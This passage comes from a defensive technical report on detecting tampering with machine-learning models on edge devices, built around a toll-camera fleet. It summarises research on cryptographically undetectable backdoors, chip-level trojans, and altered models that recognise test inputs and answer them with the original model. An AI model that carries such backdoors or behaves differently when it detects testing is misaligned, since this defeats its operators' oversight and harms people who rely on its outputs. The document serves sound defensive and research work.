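The models in these tests are small enough for some phones and Jetson modules, and an attacker's alterations would affect their token probabilities in the same way there. But LT's controlled tests ran on data-centre graphics processors with 16-bit weights, and edge devices often use fewer bits per weight. The methods' sensitivity on such devices has not yet been measured.

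A device may be easier to check than a server because it usually serves one user at a time on the same chip, which should make its arithmetic more repeatable. If it returned identical log probabilities every time, the owner could treat any difference as evidence of a change and would not need LT's statistics. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis did get identical bits from a neural processor, but they tested one chip with a different kind of model.

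B3IT's way of finding border inputs would not work with the same repeatability, since each prompt would always get the same token. An owner with the original weights could instead read the scores directly and choose prompts whose top two tokens are nearly tied. One query per prompt would then be enough, as with Le Merrer and Trédan's markers.

Checking only one output token is a bigger limitation for an assistant than for a classifier. Chauvin and colleagues note that some changes don't affect the first token, such as a setting that makes the model end its answers sooner. But a query sent through the device's ordinary assistant could reveal changes to its hidden instructions as well as its weights. LT is meant to detect changes to the instructions, but the 290 altered models don't include any. They don't include backdoors either, so the evidence that these methods detect backdoors in language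 models is indirect.

Fine-tuning with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original weights unchanged, was the hardest alteration to detect. It also lets an attacker retrain a model with little computing power. On the smallest model, one step of ordinary fine-tuning moved the weights about 3,000 times as far as one step of LoRA, and 256 LoRA steps moved them as far as one ordinary step. The tests used a very low learning rate, so each step was small. An attacker who wanted to insert a reliable backdoor would probably have to train harder, which would make the change easier to detect.

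## Tampering that test inputs miss

A test input reveals tampering only if the model's label for it changes. The alterations in the experiments above changed many labels, but an attacker who expects tests will try to change as few as possible.

### Triggers that tests never contain

Suppose an intruder gives the toll camera's model a backdoor that activates only when 32 particular pixels show one pattern of black and white. A GRID marker, in which every pixel is black or white at random, has a 1 in 2³² chance (about 1 in 4.3 billion) of containing that pattern. A million markers would together have only a 0.02% chance of activating the backdoor.

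Markers usually detect a backdoor through its side effects. Retraining a model to respond to a trigger also shifts its decision boundaries for other inputs, which is presumably why the trojan in the digit classifier changed the labels of nearly half the GRID markers. If an attacker can install a backdoor without these side effects, markers will miss it.

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved that an attacker can add a backdoor to any classifier without test inputs revealing it. The attacker creates a pair of signing keys, keeps the private one and builds the public one into the model. The altered model checks whether part of each input is a valid signature for the rest. In a photograph, the signature could occupy the lowest bits of some pixels, where nobody would see it. The model gives the attacker's answer if the signature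 is valid, and otherwise answers exactly as the original would.

A marker reveals tampering only if the original and altered models label it differently. Here, every such input carries a valid signature, so any method of choosing markers would have to forge a signature to find one without the private key. This holds even for someone who can read the whole altered model, and seeing some triggered inputs does not help anyone make new ones.

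The proof assumes that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. All digital signatures depend on the same assumption, so if it were false, secure boot would fail too. The theorem covers only testers with realistic computing power, since someone who could try every input would eventually find a signature.

Retraining may not remove such a backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues show how to convert any network into one that gives the same answers but does not change under gradient descent, the standard training method. The converted network has one more layer and is larger by at most a constant factor.

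The toll operator still has some defences. The construction does not hide the signature check inside the model, so a trustworthy hash of the model and its software would reveal the change. The backdoor is also hard to use on a road, because a pattern taped to a lorry would not produce the exact bits the trigger needs in the camera's image. However, a modified sensor driver could insert those bits, and error-correcting codes can let the trigger tolerate some wrong ones.

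### Backdoors that nobody can see in the weights

The 2022 paper also describes backdoors that stay hidden from someone who reads every weight. They threaten an operator who buys a model from a dishonest supplier, since the model's hash and signature would be in order. The main example is a network with one hidden layer, which answers yes or no according to the sign of

w₁ cos(2π(g₁·x + b₁)) + … + wₘ cos(2π(gₘ·x + bₘ)).

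An honest trainer draws the *g* and *b* values at random and learns only the *w* values from data. A malicious trainer draws the random values from a slightly different distribution, built around a secret key, which is a small vector. Adding this key to any input shifts the angle inside every cosine by about half a turn. Because cos(θ + π) = −cos θ, this changes the sign of every term and therefore of the answer.

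To tell the rigged numbers from genuine ones, an inspector would have to solve lattice problems that also underlie encryption designed to resist quantum computers. A second version, for a network with a different nonlinear function, relies on the difficulty of sparse PCA, the problem of detecting extra variation along an unknown direction that involves only a few of many variables.

Both versions apply only to networks with a single hidden layer. Anyone who sees an input before and after the attacker changes it can get the key by subtracting one from the other. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) provides working code for the cosine version. But Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) point out in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* that someone without the key can efficiently find misleading inputs at least as strong as those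 the backdoor produces.

Newer backdoor constructions cover deeper networks. Bogdanov and colleagues require the first layer to be a fixed random matrix that compresses the input, which ordinary image classifiers do not have. They also limit how much later layers can stretch or shrink differences between inputs. Under these conditions, the altered and unaltered models are so close statistically that even someone with unlimited computing power could not reliably tell them apart. The backdoor lets its creator take any input and find a distant one with nearly the same output.

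Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026), in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, attacked ordinary pre-trained classifiers, including ResNet-18 and vision transformers. On small colour photographs, the trigger worked more than 93% of the time. Three detection methods did little better than guessing, with an average advantage of 0.12, where 0 is pure guessing. The proof again relies on sparse PCA.

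That guarantee compares the backdoored model with a copy of the original whose weights contain random noise. An owner who has the original could detect the tampering by comparing hashes or the labels the two models give. Accuracy fell by at least 1.5 percentage points, so at least 1.5% of ordinary images changed label. By the formula for markers, testing 305 ordinary images would reveal a changed label with 99% confidence. The attack is therefore most dangerous to someone who receives a model from a stranger and has nothing to compare it with.

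An attacker who can only add mislabelled examples to the training data is more limited. Kaneko (2026) argues in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that installing a trigger rule by training on labelled examples means learning that rule. A defender with as many labelled examples can learn it the same way, and if the rule is too hard to learn, the attacker cannot install it either. The defender needs full access to the model and examples of triggered inputs, which may be hard to get. The result covers reconstructing the trigger rule, not detecting that a backdoor exists, and it does not apply to an intruder who edits weights directly.

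### Removing a backdoor without finding it

If an intruder altered the model after release, the toll operator can undo the change without detecting it by restoring the signed version from verified storage. A backdoor in the signed version needs another remedy. In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) compare repairing a model without detecting the tampering to handwashing, which removes unseen germs.

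Their introductory example is a program that adds and subtracts whole numbers modulo *n* but gives wrong answers for a random 15% of inputs. To compute *x* + *y* safely, the user picks a random number *u* and has the program compute *x* + *u*, *y* − *u*, and the sum of those two answers. For 37 + 45 with *u* = 20, the program computes 57, then 25, then 82. All three steps are correct about 0.85³ = 61% of the time. Repeating the procedure with new values of *u* and taking the most common answer makes an error very unlikely. An attacker who corrupts the answer to 37 + 45 gains little, because the user is very unlikely to request that sum directly.

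The paper proves that similar methods, using only queries to the model, work for machine-learning tasks whose correct answers are close to a linear function, a polynomial or certain other simple functions, such as shallow decision trees. For a linear function, the defender can calculate the value at one point from the values at other, random points, and so avoid querying the model on the input that the attacker prepared. There is no known way to work out whether a photograph shows a lorry from the labels of random other photographs, so the method does not yet protect a camera.

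A more widely applicable remedy is to run the model on several copies of the input, each with different random noise added, and average the answers. Goldwasser and colleagues showed in 2022 that this works when the noise is much larger than the attacker's change to the input. But more noise makes ordinary answers less accurate, and an attacker who knows the noise level can make a larger change. The attacker can also corrupt the model's answers for every input close to a chosen one, so that all the noisy copies get the wrong label.

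### Software that recognises tests

An intruder can keep the original model on the device to answer tests while an altered model handles real traffic. This requires space for both models and a way to recognise tests. Recognising tests is often easy. A stored image that reaches the toll camera over the network instead of from its sensor must be a test. If the operator signs test queries so that the camera will return several labels, the signature also identifies them as tests. A GRID marker looks like static, which a working traffic camera would rarely record.

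He and colleagues made their sensitive samples resemble ordinary photographs for this reason, but Hoque and colleagues proved that a natural appearance cannot completely disguise a sensitive input. Suppose the intruder makes a randomly altered copy of the model and treats an input as a test whenever the copy and the original disagree. Inputs made with SDBF, the most sensitive method in their comparison, changed label under 49.4% of alterations, and ordinary images under 7.1%. The rule would correctly identify 49.4% of the tests and 92.9% of the ordinary images, an average of 71.1%. In general, if tests are more likely than ordinary images to change label by a margin Δ, someone can always achieve an average of at least

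(1 + Δ) / 2.

Real detectors are much better at recognising test inputs because the process that creates those inputs leaves other traces. Hoque and colleagues trained detectors on the model's scores and internal activations, which an intruder who controls the device can read. They then calculated how many queries an owner would need for a 95% chance of seeing ten changed labels if the device used the original model to answer every test it recognised.

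| Test inputs | Share the detector flagged | Queries needed |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary images | 1.2% | 221 |
| MiSentry | 96.1% | 2,589 |
| PublicCheck | 98.1% | 4,082 |
| IBSF | 99.9% | 96,400 |
| SSF | 99.8% | 151,400 |
| SDBF | 100% | At least 708,000 |
| PublicCheck, with a detector trained on MiSentry | 24.9% | 66 |

Detecting tampering by an intruder who knows the method therefore takes far fewer queries with ordinary images than with any of the special inputs. The exception is in the last row, where the detector was trained on the wrong method. If a device always gives the same answers to the same inputs, its owner needs to see only one changed label, rather than ten, to detect tampering. At the 7% rate of changed labels in these tests, 42 ordinary images give a 95% chance of seeing at least one. Detecting subtler alterations would take many more images, and Le Merrer and Trédan's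 mildest alteration changed no labels in their test set.

Hoque and colleagues also tried to make inputs that are both sensitive and hard to recognise. Their detector still flagged 76.4% of the inputs that the new method successfully modified. These inputs changed label under only 7.19% of alterations, hardly more often than ordinary images.

### What careful testing gains

The operator should keep the markers secret by storing them off the camera until the test. If they are stored on the camera, an intruder can copy the original model's labels for them, or train the altered model to give the same labels.

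A device can record any test it receives, so an operator who keeps using the same markers loses this advantage after the first round. Wang and colleagues recommend choosing test inputs at random and using each only once, which is practical only if the inputs are easy to make. Fresh inputs do not help if the intruder has the original model and can recognise them. Oesch and colleagues point out that the correct answers are no longer secret once someone has extracted the model.

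Natural-looking test inputs get past simple filters, and they are harder to detect if the intruder does not know how the owner makes them. A detector trained on inputs from the four other methods caught 54.4% of PublicCheck's inputs, while one trained on PublicCheck's own inputs caught 98.1%. An operator could also send a hired lorry past the camera at an unannounced time and then check the bill. Because the image would come from the real sensor, nothing about it would distinguish the test from ordinary traffic. However, this method is too expensive for frequent use, and it tests only a few inputs, which are unlikely to be close to a decision boundary.

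Even a test that nobody can recognise fails if an intruder uses the original model for every vehicle except one haulier's lorries. The software then needs to recognise only those lorries, not the test inputs.

### A reference that already contains the backdoor

Markers cannot reveal a backdoor that was in the owner's original model, but a canary can if its correct answer comes from a source other than that model, such as a person who has looked at the picture. Oesch and colleagues warn, however, that a limited set of canaries cannot rule out a trigger that nobody tested.

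The toll operator could make its tests more likely to reveal a trigger by including lorries with stickers, unusual logos or reflective tape, which a driver might use as triggers. Checking real traffic also helps, because the attacker has to use the trigger to benefit from it. Suppose one haulier's lorries pass the camera 300 times with a trigger, and the operator compares a random 1% of all labels with an independent detector in the road. The chance of checking at least one of those passages is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or 95%. Untampered models also make mistakes, so the operator would need to check more than one passage per haulier and look for hauliers with an unusual number of errors.

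The software that prepares a model for a device can also introduce a backdoor. *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (2025), a survey, covers backdoors in a network's structure, including ones that a compiler inserts. Fine-tuning may not remove them because they do not depend on particular weights. The survey recommends removing suspicious branches and re-exporting the model with a trusted, signed compiler.

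If the operator records the expected labels after compilation, they come from a model that already contains any backdoor the compiler added, but if the labels are recorded before compilation, harmless rounding differences may look like tampering. The operator can instead make two comparisons. On a trusted computer, the operator compares the model's labels before and after compilation and investigates any differences. The operator then compares each camera's labels with those from the compiled version, which should be identical.

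### HAMLOCK: a backdoor split between model and chip

*HAMLOCK* (Amgain, Lobo and colleagues, October 2025) describes an attack that needs both altered weights and a malicious chip. The altered model reacts internally to a trigger but still labels the picture correctly. A circuit hidden in the chip detects the reaction and changes the final answer. The attack targets custom accelerators, which many companies pay outside firms to design or make, rather than general-purpose processors or graphics cards.

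The paper considers two supply chains. In the first, the victim downloads a model that already contains the altered weights and sends it to a dishonest chip maker. In the second, the victim trains a clean model and the chip maker alters it.

The team tested three versions of the attack on handwritten digits, traffic signs and two collections of photographs. Without the malicious circuit, triggered pictures received the attacker's label at most 0.6% of the time. With the circuit, two versions succeeded every time and the third 93 to 100% of the time. Accuracy on ordinary pictures fell by 0 to 2.8 percentage points.

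| Check | What the team examined | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse and MNTD, which look for backdoored models | Altered model without the chip | Detected none |
| IBD-PSC and TED, which look for triggered inputs using the model's internals | Altered model without the chip | About as good as guessing |
| STRIP and BBCaL, which look for triggered inputs using only the answers | Altered model, with and without the simulated malicious hardware | Mostly close to guessing |
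| Fine-tuning and pruning | Attack after the defender had modified the model | Still succeeded at least 89.5% of the time |

The second row is stronger evidence of stealth than the third because IBD-PSC and TED readily detected DFBA, an earlier backdoor that works without special hardware. STRIP and BBCaL mostly missed DFBA too, so their failure is weak evidence that moving part of a backdoor into the chip makes it harder to detect.

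The team estimated from chip designs that the circuit would add at most 0.1% to the chip's area. The extra power was usually below 0.1%, but reached 3.4% for one small accelerator. They argue that hardware inspection would be impractical because these additions are small and trying enough inputs is difficult, but they did not test whether inspection would find the circuit.

They did not test markers either, but what markers could detect depends largely on whether the owner downloaded or trained the model. An owner who downloaded the altered model would record its answers as correct, and the finished device would match them on any marker without the trigger. An owner who trained the model could see some labels change. In one test on small photographs, accuracy fell by 1.7 points, which 269 ordinary images would reveal with 99% confidence. In other tests accuracy barely fell, so far more images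 might be needed.

Another possible defence is to rerun the model on some real frames using a separate processor that the chip maker does not control. The altered model labels triggered pictures correctly without the circuit, so the two processors' outputs would differ when the circuit acted. Testing only before installation would be less reliable, since Amgain and colleagues note that such a circuit could stay inactive for months.

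### False alarms from honest changes

Researchers who study behavioural checks, including Le Merrer and Trédan, often count ordinary engineering work such as quantisation as tampering. This makes sense for a customer who pays a cloud provider for the full model. A toll operator who compresses the model to fit on a camera has done nothing wrong, but the results from the test inputs do not show whether a change was legitimate or malicious.

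Wang and colleagues report that fewer than ten queries were enough to detect every compressed model in their tests. If the operator recorded the expected labels from the uncompressed model but shipped the compressed one, every camera that nobody had tampered with could raise a false alarm.

Updates to the model also cause false alarms, and updates to the inference runtime, the preprocessing code or the accelerator's firmware can too. Some protective measures may have the same effect. For example, Oesch and colleagues discuss rearranging and rescaling a network's weights on each device to make physical theft harder. This leaves the network's answers unchanged in exact arithmetic, but rounding and quantisation may change them.

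The expected labels must therefore come from the deployed build, and the operator must know which release each camera is running. A fleet with two kinds of accelerator needs two sets of labels. Cameras that retrain their models on local data have no fixed set of expected labels, so the operator can check only whether they still classify clear-cut canaries correctly.

Even apparently identical cameras can differ in rare cases, and these differences add up across a fleet. Suppose each of 100 markers has a 0.1% chance of changing label on an untouched camera, independently of the others. The table compares an alarm after one changed label with an alarm after three.

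| Alarm rule | False alarms per 1,000 untouched cameras | Detection if tampering changes 10% of markers | Detection if tampering changes 1% of markers |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one changed label | 95 | 99.997% | 63% |
| At least three changed labels | 0.15 | 99.8% | 7.9% |

The stricter rule nearly eliminates false alarms and still detects large alterations, but it misses most small ones. Alternatively, the operator can run every marker many times on several trusted cameras and discard any marker whose label varies. A single changed label can then still trigger the alarm, but the discarded markers are probably the ones closest to a decision boundary, which are also the most sensitive to tampering.

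The right balance depends on what happens after an alarm. Oesch and colleagues warn that quarantining a healthy drone or interrupting a heart monitor can do as much harm as an attack. A false alarm on the toll camera might lead only to a repeat test or a technician's visit, so its operator can accept more of them.

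## Using the defences together across a fleet

A toll operator with 10,000 cameras has to decide which of these defences to combine, how often to run the checks, and what to do when a check raises an alarm. The table compares how the defences described so far handle seven kinds of tampering. It assumes that the operator has fully set up each defence, for example by extending verified storage to the model.

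| Tampering | What prevents it | What can reveal it | What misses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swapped model file | Verified storage that covers the model, or a signature check at each load | Attestation that measures the model; markers | Jetson's secure boot alone, which stops at the kernel and initrd |
| Return to an old signed version | Rollback protection | Attestation against a current approved list; markers whose labels differ between versions | Signature checks and hash trees |
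| Kernel compromise after start-up | Nothing reliably, though patching makes it harder and a TEE can keep the model out of reach | Repeated hashing of the kernel from the Secure World; markers, if the intruder does not recognise them | Secure boot, verified storage, start-up measurements |
| Flipped bits in memory | Error-correcting memory, in part | Sums over groups of weights; Freivalds' check; markers whose labels change | Secure boot, verified storage, any hash computed before the flip |
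| Altered preprocessing | Verified storage that covers the code and its settings | Attestation that measures both; canaries that pass through the same code as real frames | Hashes of the weights; a TEE that holds only the network |
| Malicious official release | Nothing on the device | Canaries labelled by people and spot checks of traffic, if they include the trigger | Secure boot, verified storage, attestation, markers recorded from that release |
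| Hardware trojan | Nothing on the device | Rerunning real frames on another supplier's processor | Software measurements; canaries without the trigger |

The operator can block swapped files, old versions and stored changes to preprocessing with mechanisms that need few resources once they are in place. The operator has to stop malicious releases and hardware trojans earlier, by reviewing each release before signing it and choosing chip suppliers carefully.

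Several defences in the table can also fail together. An intruder in the kernel might both evade the markers and falsify a hash that ordinary software reports. Oesch and colleagues warn against assuming that the protection from combined defences adds up. They list as an open research question whether such defences keep their benefits against an attacker who adapts to them.

### Preparing and updating a camera

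In January, a technician prepares a new camera. The technician burns the fuses, replaces the default keys, and has the chip generate its own attestation key, then registers the public half of that key along with the camera's serial number and location. The camera also gets its own key for authenticating labels.

Oesch and colleagues recommend separate credentials with limited authority, and say that no device should be able to sign releases for the fleet. Devices need different identities as well as different keys. NIST's *CVE-2026-24148* (2026) describes a start-up flaw in Jetson software that could expose encrypted data, or let an attacker alter data, on devices that share a machine ID. Devices can end up with the same ID if a maker copies one finished disk image onto all of them.

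The office also needs a precise description of what the camera should be running. Oesch and colleagues propose an approved manifest for each device, covering its model, preprocessing, runtime, accelerator configuration and allowed versions. For the toll camera, the manifest might list software hashes, the accelerator's firmware version and a permitted range for the score threshold. The range would let the office adjust the threshold each month without approving a new hash.

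The camera receives the manifest through signed updates with rollback protection, because old software would pass a check against an old manifest. The expected labels for canaries stay at the office.

A manifest of fixed hashes does not suit a device that rearranges its weights at each start to hinder physical theft, because the weights' hash changes every time. Oesch and colleagues suggest approving the source model and the code that rearranges it instead, but they regard making this work as a research problem.

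In February, the camera goes up on its pole. Each time it starts, it proves its state to the office and receives the key that decrypts the model. The operator has to decide what happens if the network is down. One option is to let the trusted application keep the key for a week after the camera's last successful attestation. A longer period would keep more cameras working through an outage, but also give an intruder who has cut the connection more time with a usable model.

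When the first update arrives in March, the office installs it on 100 cameras, compares their labels with those from a trusted camera of the same type, and then installs it on the rest. The manifest allows both the old and new versions until the rollout ends. The office then removes the old version from the manifest, and the cameras raise their stored minimum version numbers.

Sen and Dasgupta (2026), in *Trustworthy Edge AI*, warn that a compromised update server can spread malicious code widely. If the signing key stays offline, an intruder on the server can withhold updates but cannot produce a release that the cameras will accept. If updates were withheld, attestation would show that the cameras were still running the old version.

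### Canaries inside attested code

From April, the office sends canaries every week at unpredictable times. An intruder in the kernel could answer them with the original model and use an altered one for traffic. The office can make this much harder by having one attested program process both the canaries and the traffic.

On the camera, a trusted application would hold the model, the preprocessing code and the key that authenticates labels. The office would encrypt each canary so that only this application can read it. The application would process the canary with the same code it uses for frames from the sensor, then encrypt the label and return it. This arrangement combines mechanisms from the earlier designs, but Oesch and colleagues do not describe it.

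The office must also reject traffic labels that lack a valid authentication code. Otherwise an intruder could let the trusted application process the canaries while another program labels the vehicles.

| Evasion | Does the arrangement stop it? |
|---|---|
| Using the original model for tests and an altered one for traffic | Yes, because the altered model cannot use the label key |
| Answering from a list of stored labels | Yes, for the same reason |
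| Forwarding the canary to an untouched camera | Yes, because that camera has different keys |
| Recognising a canary by its content | Yes, although the intruder can still see that a message arrived |
| Replacing frames from the sensor and leaving canaries alone | Only if the Secure World also controls the sensor |
| Exploiting a flaw in the trusted application | No |
| Hiding a backdoor in the approved release or the chip | No, unless a canary contains the trigger |

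An attacker who controls the kernel can still evade these defences, most easily by replacing camera frames, because canary inputs do not pass through the sensor driver. Driving a hired lorry past the camera would test the path through the driver.

Canaries are still worth sending when the office has an attested hash of the model, because they can reveal bits that have flipped since the camera loaded the weights or an accelerator that has started making errors. The arrangement requires the whole model to fit in the TEE, or any arithmetic done outside it to be checked.

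### How many alarms are real

Suppose five of the 10,000 cameras are running altered software. The weekly check detects 99% of tampered cameras and raises a false alarm on 0.1% of untouched ones. On average it produces:

- 5 × 0.99 = 4.95 alerts from tampered cameras;
- 9,995 × 0.001 = 9.995 alerts from untouched cameras.

The office therefore gets about 15 alerts, and only a third of them are real. The false alarm rate is just 0.1%, but there are 1,999 untouched cameras for every tampered one.

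In general, if a fraction π of the fleet is tampered with, *d* is the detection rate and *f* the false alarm rate, the share of alerts that are real is

dπ / (dπ + f(1 − π)).

The share of alerts that are real depends heavily on the size of the attack. If an intruder used a shared flaw to alter 1,000 cameras, the same check would give 990 real alerts and nine false ones. A sudden rise in alerts may also mean that the office recorded the wrong expected labels for an update. Staff can check whether the affected cameras share a software version or accelerator type, though an attack could follow the same pattern.

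Repeating the check every week makes false alarms a larger part of the work. The office would probably find all five tampered cameras in the first round or two, but false alarms would continue and, if they occur at random, total about 520 over 52 rounds.

A second check on the 15 flagged cameras can remove most of the false alarms if its errors are independent of the first check's. The figures in the table apply if the second check has the same error rates as the first.

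| Second check | Tampered cameras still flagged | Untouched cameras still flagged | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.95 | 10.0 | 33% |
| Errors independent | 4.90 | 0.01 | 99.8% |
| Half the false alarms have a lasting cause | 4.90 | 5.0 | 49% |
| All errors repeat | 4.95 | 10.0 | 33% |

False alarms are plausibly independent if they come from temporary faults, such as a corrupted message. But a rounding difference in one camera's chip persists, so the same marker will get the same wrong label every time the office sends it. Fresh markers would help somewhat. An attestation report or a detector in the road would help more, because rounding does not affect either.

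The office can instead run two checks on every camera and investigate if either raises an alarm. If the checks' errors are independent, the chance of missing a tampered camera falls from 1% to 0.01%, but false alarms roughly double to 20. If both checks depend on the same kernel, an intruder who controls that kernel may defeat both, and the second check adds little protection.

### An alarm in October

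In October, the camera gives wrong labels for three of 20 canaries. It had passed the previous check a week earlier. If 20,000 vehicles pass it each day, up to 140,000 labels are now in doubt, and possibly more, since an earlier pass does not prove that the camera was untouched. The office could proceed as follows:

1. It holds back bills based on those labels, but lets the camera keep working.
2. It sends fresh canaries, requests new attestation evidence and compares traffic counts with the detector in the road.
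3. If these confirm the problem, it copies the logs and whatever it can of the working memory, because a restart would erase changes that exist only there.
4. It revokes the camera's credentials and restarts it from a protected recovery partition, which installs the current signed release.
5. It issues new credentials once the camera has passed attestation and a new set of canaries.

If someone has opened the casing, the office should replace the camera, because that person may have extracted the attestation key. Reinstalling the software is also not enough if the intruder used a flaw in the current release, because the other 9,999 cameras would still have the same flaw.

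This procedure matches the division in SP 800-193, NIST's guidelines on firmware, the low-level software that controls a device's hardware. According to NIST's *How Do You Protect Firmware from Attacks?* (2018), the guidelines describe mechanisms for protecting a system against unauthorised changes, detecting any that occur, and recovering securely. NIST wrote them for system makers and component suppliers, and suggests that buyers may find them useful too. A buyer could ask whether a compromised operating system can alter the recovery software, since a camera cannot recover safely with code that the intruder has changed.

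Oesch and colleagues want recovery plans to cover revocation, issuing new credentials, and devices that are only sometimes online. Revocation can cut a camera off from future keys and updates. But an attacker who has already copied the model's weights can study them to find images the model misclassifies, then use those images against every camera running the same model.

To limit this, Oesch and colleagues discuss giving devices different models, trained for example from different random starting points. It is not yet clear how well this would work, because pictures that fool one model often fool others trained independently. Oesch and colleagues propose testing it by extracting models from a few devices and attacking others the attacker has not seen. The operator would have to train, validate and update every version, and record a separate set of markers for each. Different models would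 not help if the cameras shared a key or a firmware flaw.

### When stopping a device does harm

The toll operator can keep a suspect camera running while it investigates, because the worst likely result is some wrong bills. With a drone or a heart monitor, both shutting the device down and leaving it running can be dangerous.

Let *M* be the harm from leaving a tampered device running until someone can inspect it, *S* the harm from stopping a healthy one, and *p* the chance that the alarm is real. Ignoring any harm from stopping a tampered device, stopping is the better choice only if

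pM > (1 − p)S.

With the weekly check above, *p* is a third, so stopping the device is justified only if *M* is more than twice *S*. If a second check with independent errors also flags the device, stopping would be justified even if *S* were 490 times *M*. Confirming an alarm quickly can therefore matter more than shutting the device down quickly, if it can operate safely in the meantime.

Attackers can also exploit an automatic shutdown. Oesch and colleagues point out that someone who deliberately triggers a tamper alarm may be able to disable a satellite or a heart monitor at a critical moment. They are discussing protections built into hardware, but the point applies equally to a behavioural check that an attacker can cause to fail.

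When tampering is suspected, limiting what a device does is often safer than shutting it down. A heart monitor could stop relying on its neural network but keep displaying the raw signal, sound a simple alarm when the pulse leaves a set range, and alert the clinic that the monitor needs replacing. A drone could land under its ordinary flight controller and refuse to take off again. These fallbacks must run on software and hardware that the suspected tampering has not reached, and the maker must test them before they are needed.

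Devices that lose contact with their owner need similar rules. Oesch and colleagues ask makers to define in advance what a device may keep doing while nobody can verify it. They would judge these policies by how well they work during realistic failures and attacks, as well as by detection accuracy.

### The patching load

Installing security updates promptly can prevent many alarms and intrusions, but in a large fleet the work is continuous. Security NEXT reports that NVIDIA's bulletin of 24 November 2026 rated one of its ten flaws critical, eight high and one medium. Besides the video library flaw described earlier, a flaw on the Orin series, scored 8.8, could let an attacker gain privileges or crash the device by writing outside the permitted memory. Another, on both Orin and Thor, could allow data tampering.

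This was at least the third set of Jetson security fixes since the end of March. stack.watch's *NVIDIA Jetson* lists four security bulletins for 2025: two in February, one in July and one in October. The operating system needs its own fixes. Ubuntu's *USN-8631-3* (2026), published in August, announced fixes to the Linux kernel for IGX, NVIDIA's related line of industrial computers. One of the flaws, which let someone nearby inject Wi-Fi packets, resulted from an incorrect fix for a flaw catalogued in 2020.

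For each bulletin, the operator must first check whether its cameras contain the affected software. The toll camera deletes its pictures, so it may not need the video library. If an update is necessary, the operator tests it with the model, records new hashes and expected labels for every hardware version, and changes the manifest. Skipping the last two steps would cause false alarms across the fleet.

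Four updates a year would mean 40,000 installations. If 0.5% of them failed and needed a technician, the operator would pay for 200 roadside visits. If another 3% of cameras were offline during each rollout, 300 would still have the old version when it ended. The office could withhold the model's key from those cameras until they had updated, but they would need another way to get the update. Allowing them a few days to catch up would keep the toll system working but would leave known flaws open for longer.

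### The EU Cyber Resilience Act

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (Regulation 2024/2847) will make some of this work a legal requirement. It applies to hardware and software sold in the EU that is likely to connect to a device or network, which would include the toll camera. Most of the duties fall on the manufacturer.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 10 December 2024 | The Act enters into force |
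| 11 June 2026 | Rules on the bodies that assess products |
| 11 September 2026 | Duty to report exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents |
| 11 December 2027 | The remaining provisions, including those on integrity and updates |

The integrity requirement covers stored, transmitted and processed data, commands, programs and configuration. A product must protect them against changes "not authorised by the user" and report any corruption. This seems to include a model file and its score threshold. The requirement does not prescribe secure boot, attestation or any other mechanism, and manufacturers apply it where relevant, based on a risk assessment. Protection against unauthorised changes might not catch a backdoor in an official release, because the user may have authorised the installation.

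Manufacturers must also sell products without known exploitable vulnerabilities and make it possible to fix later ones through security updates. Where applicable, updates must install automatically by default, with an option to postpone them or opt out. The accompanying rules on handling vulnerabilities, reproduced in Danish Standards' *essential cybersecurity requirements and definitions* (2025), require manufacturers to fix flaws without delay and to keep a software bill of materials, a machine-readable list of at least the main components in the product. A camera maker could use this list to check quickly whether NVIDIA's video library was installed.

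The reporting duty already applies. According to The Brussels Times' *EU mandates rapid disclosure of cyber vulnerabilities in digital products* (2026), manufacturers must give an early warning within 24 hours of learning of an actively exploited vulnerability or a severe incident, and submit a full notification within 72 hours. A final report on a vulnerability is due within 14 days of a fix or other remedy becoming available, and one on a severe incident within a month. Breaches of the reporting duty or the security requirements can bring fines of up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

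Manufacturers must also report on products placed on the market before 11 December 2027, but those products have to meet the other requirements only if they are substantially modified on or after that date. A substantial modification is a change that affects a product's compliance with the security requirements or alters its intended purpose. A toll camera bought in 2026 could therefore stay at the roadside for ten years without having to meet the integrity requirement.

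The Act also excludes medical devices and motor vehicles covered by their own EU rules, along with products certified under EU aviation law. A heart monitor or a certified drone would normally fall outside it, but an uncertified drone could be covered. Buyers can set stricter conditions than the Act does, so the toll operator could require verified storage for the model, separate device keys and a tested recovery process in its next camera contract.
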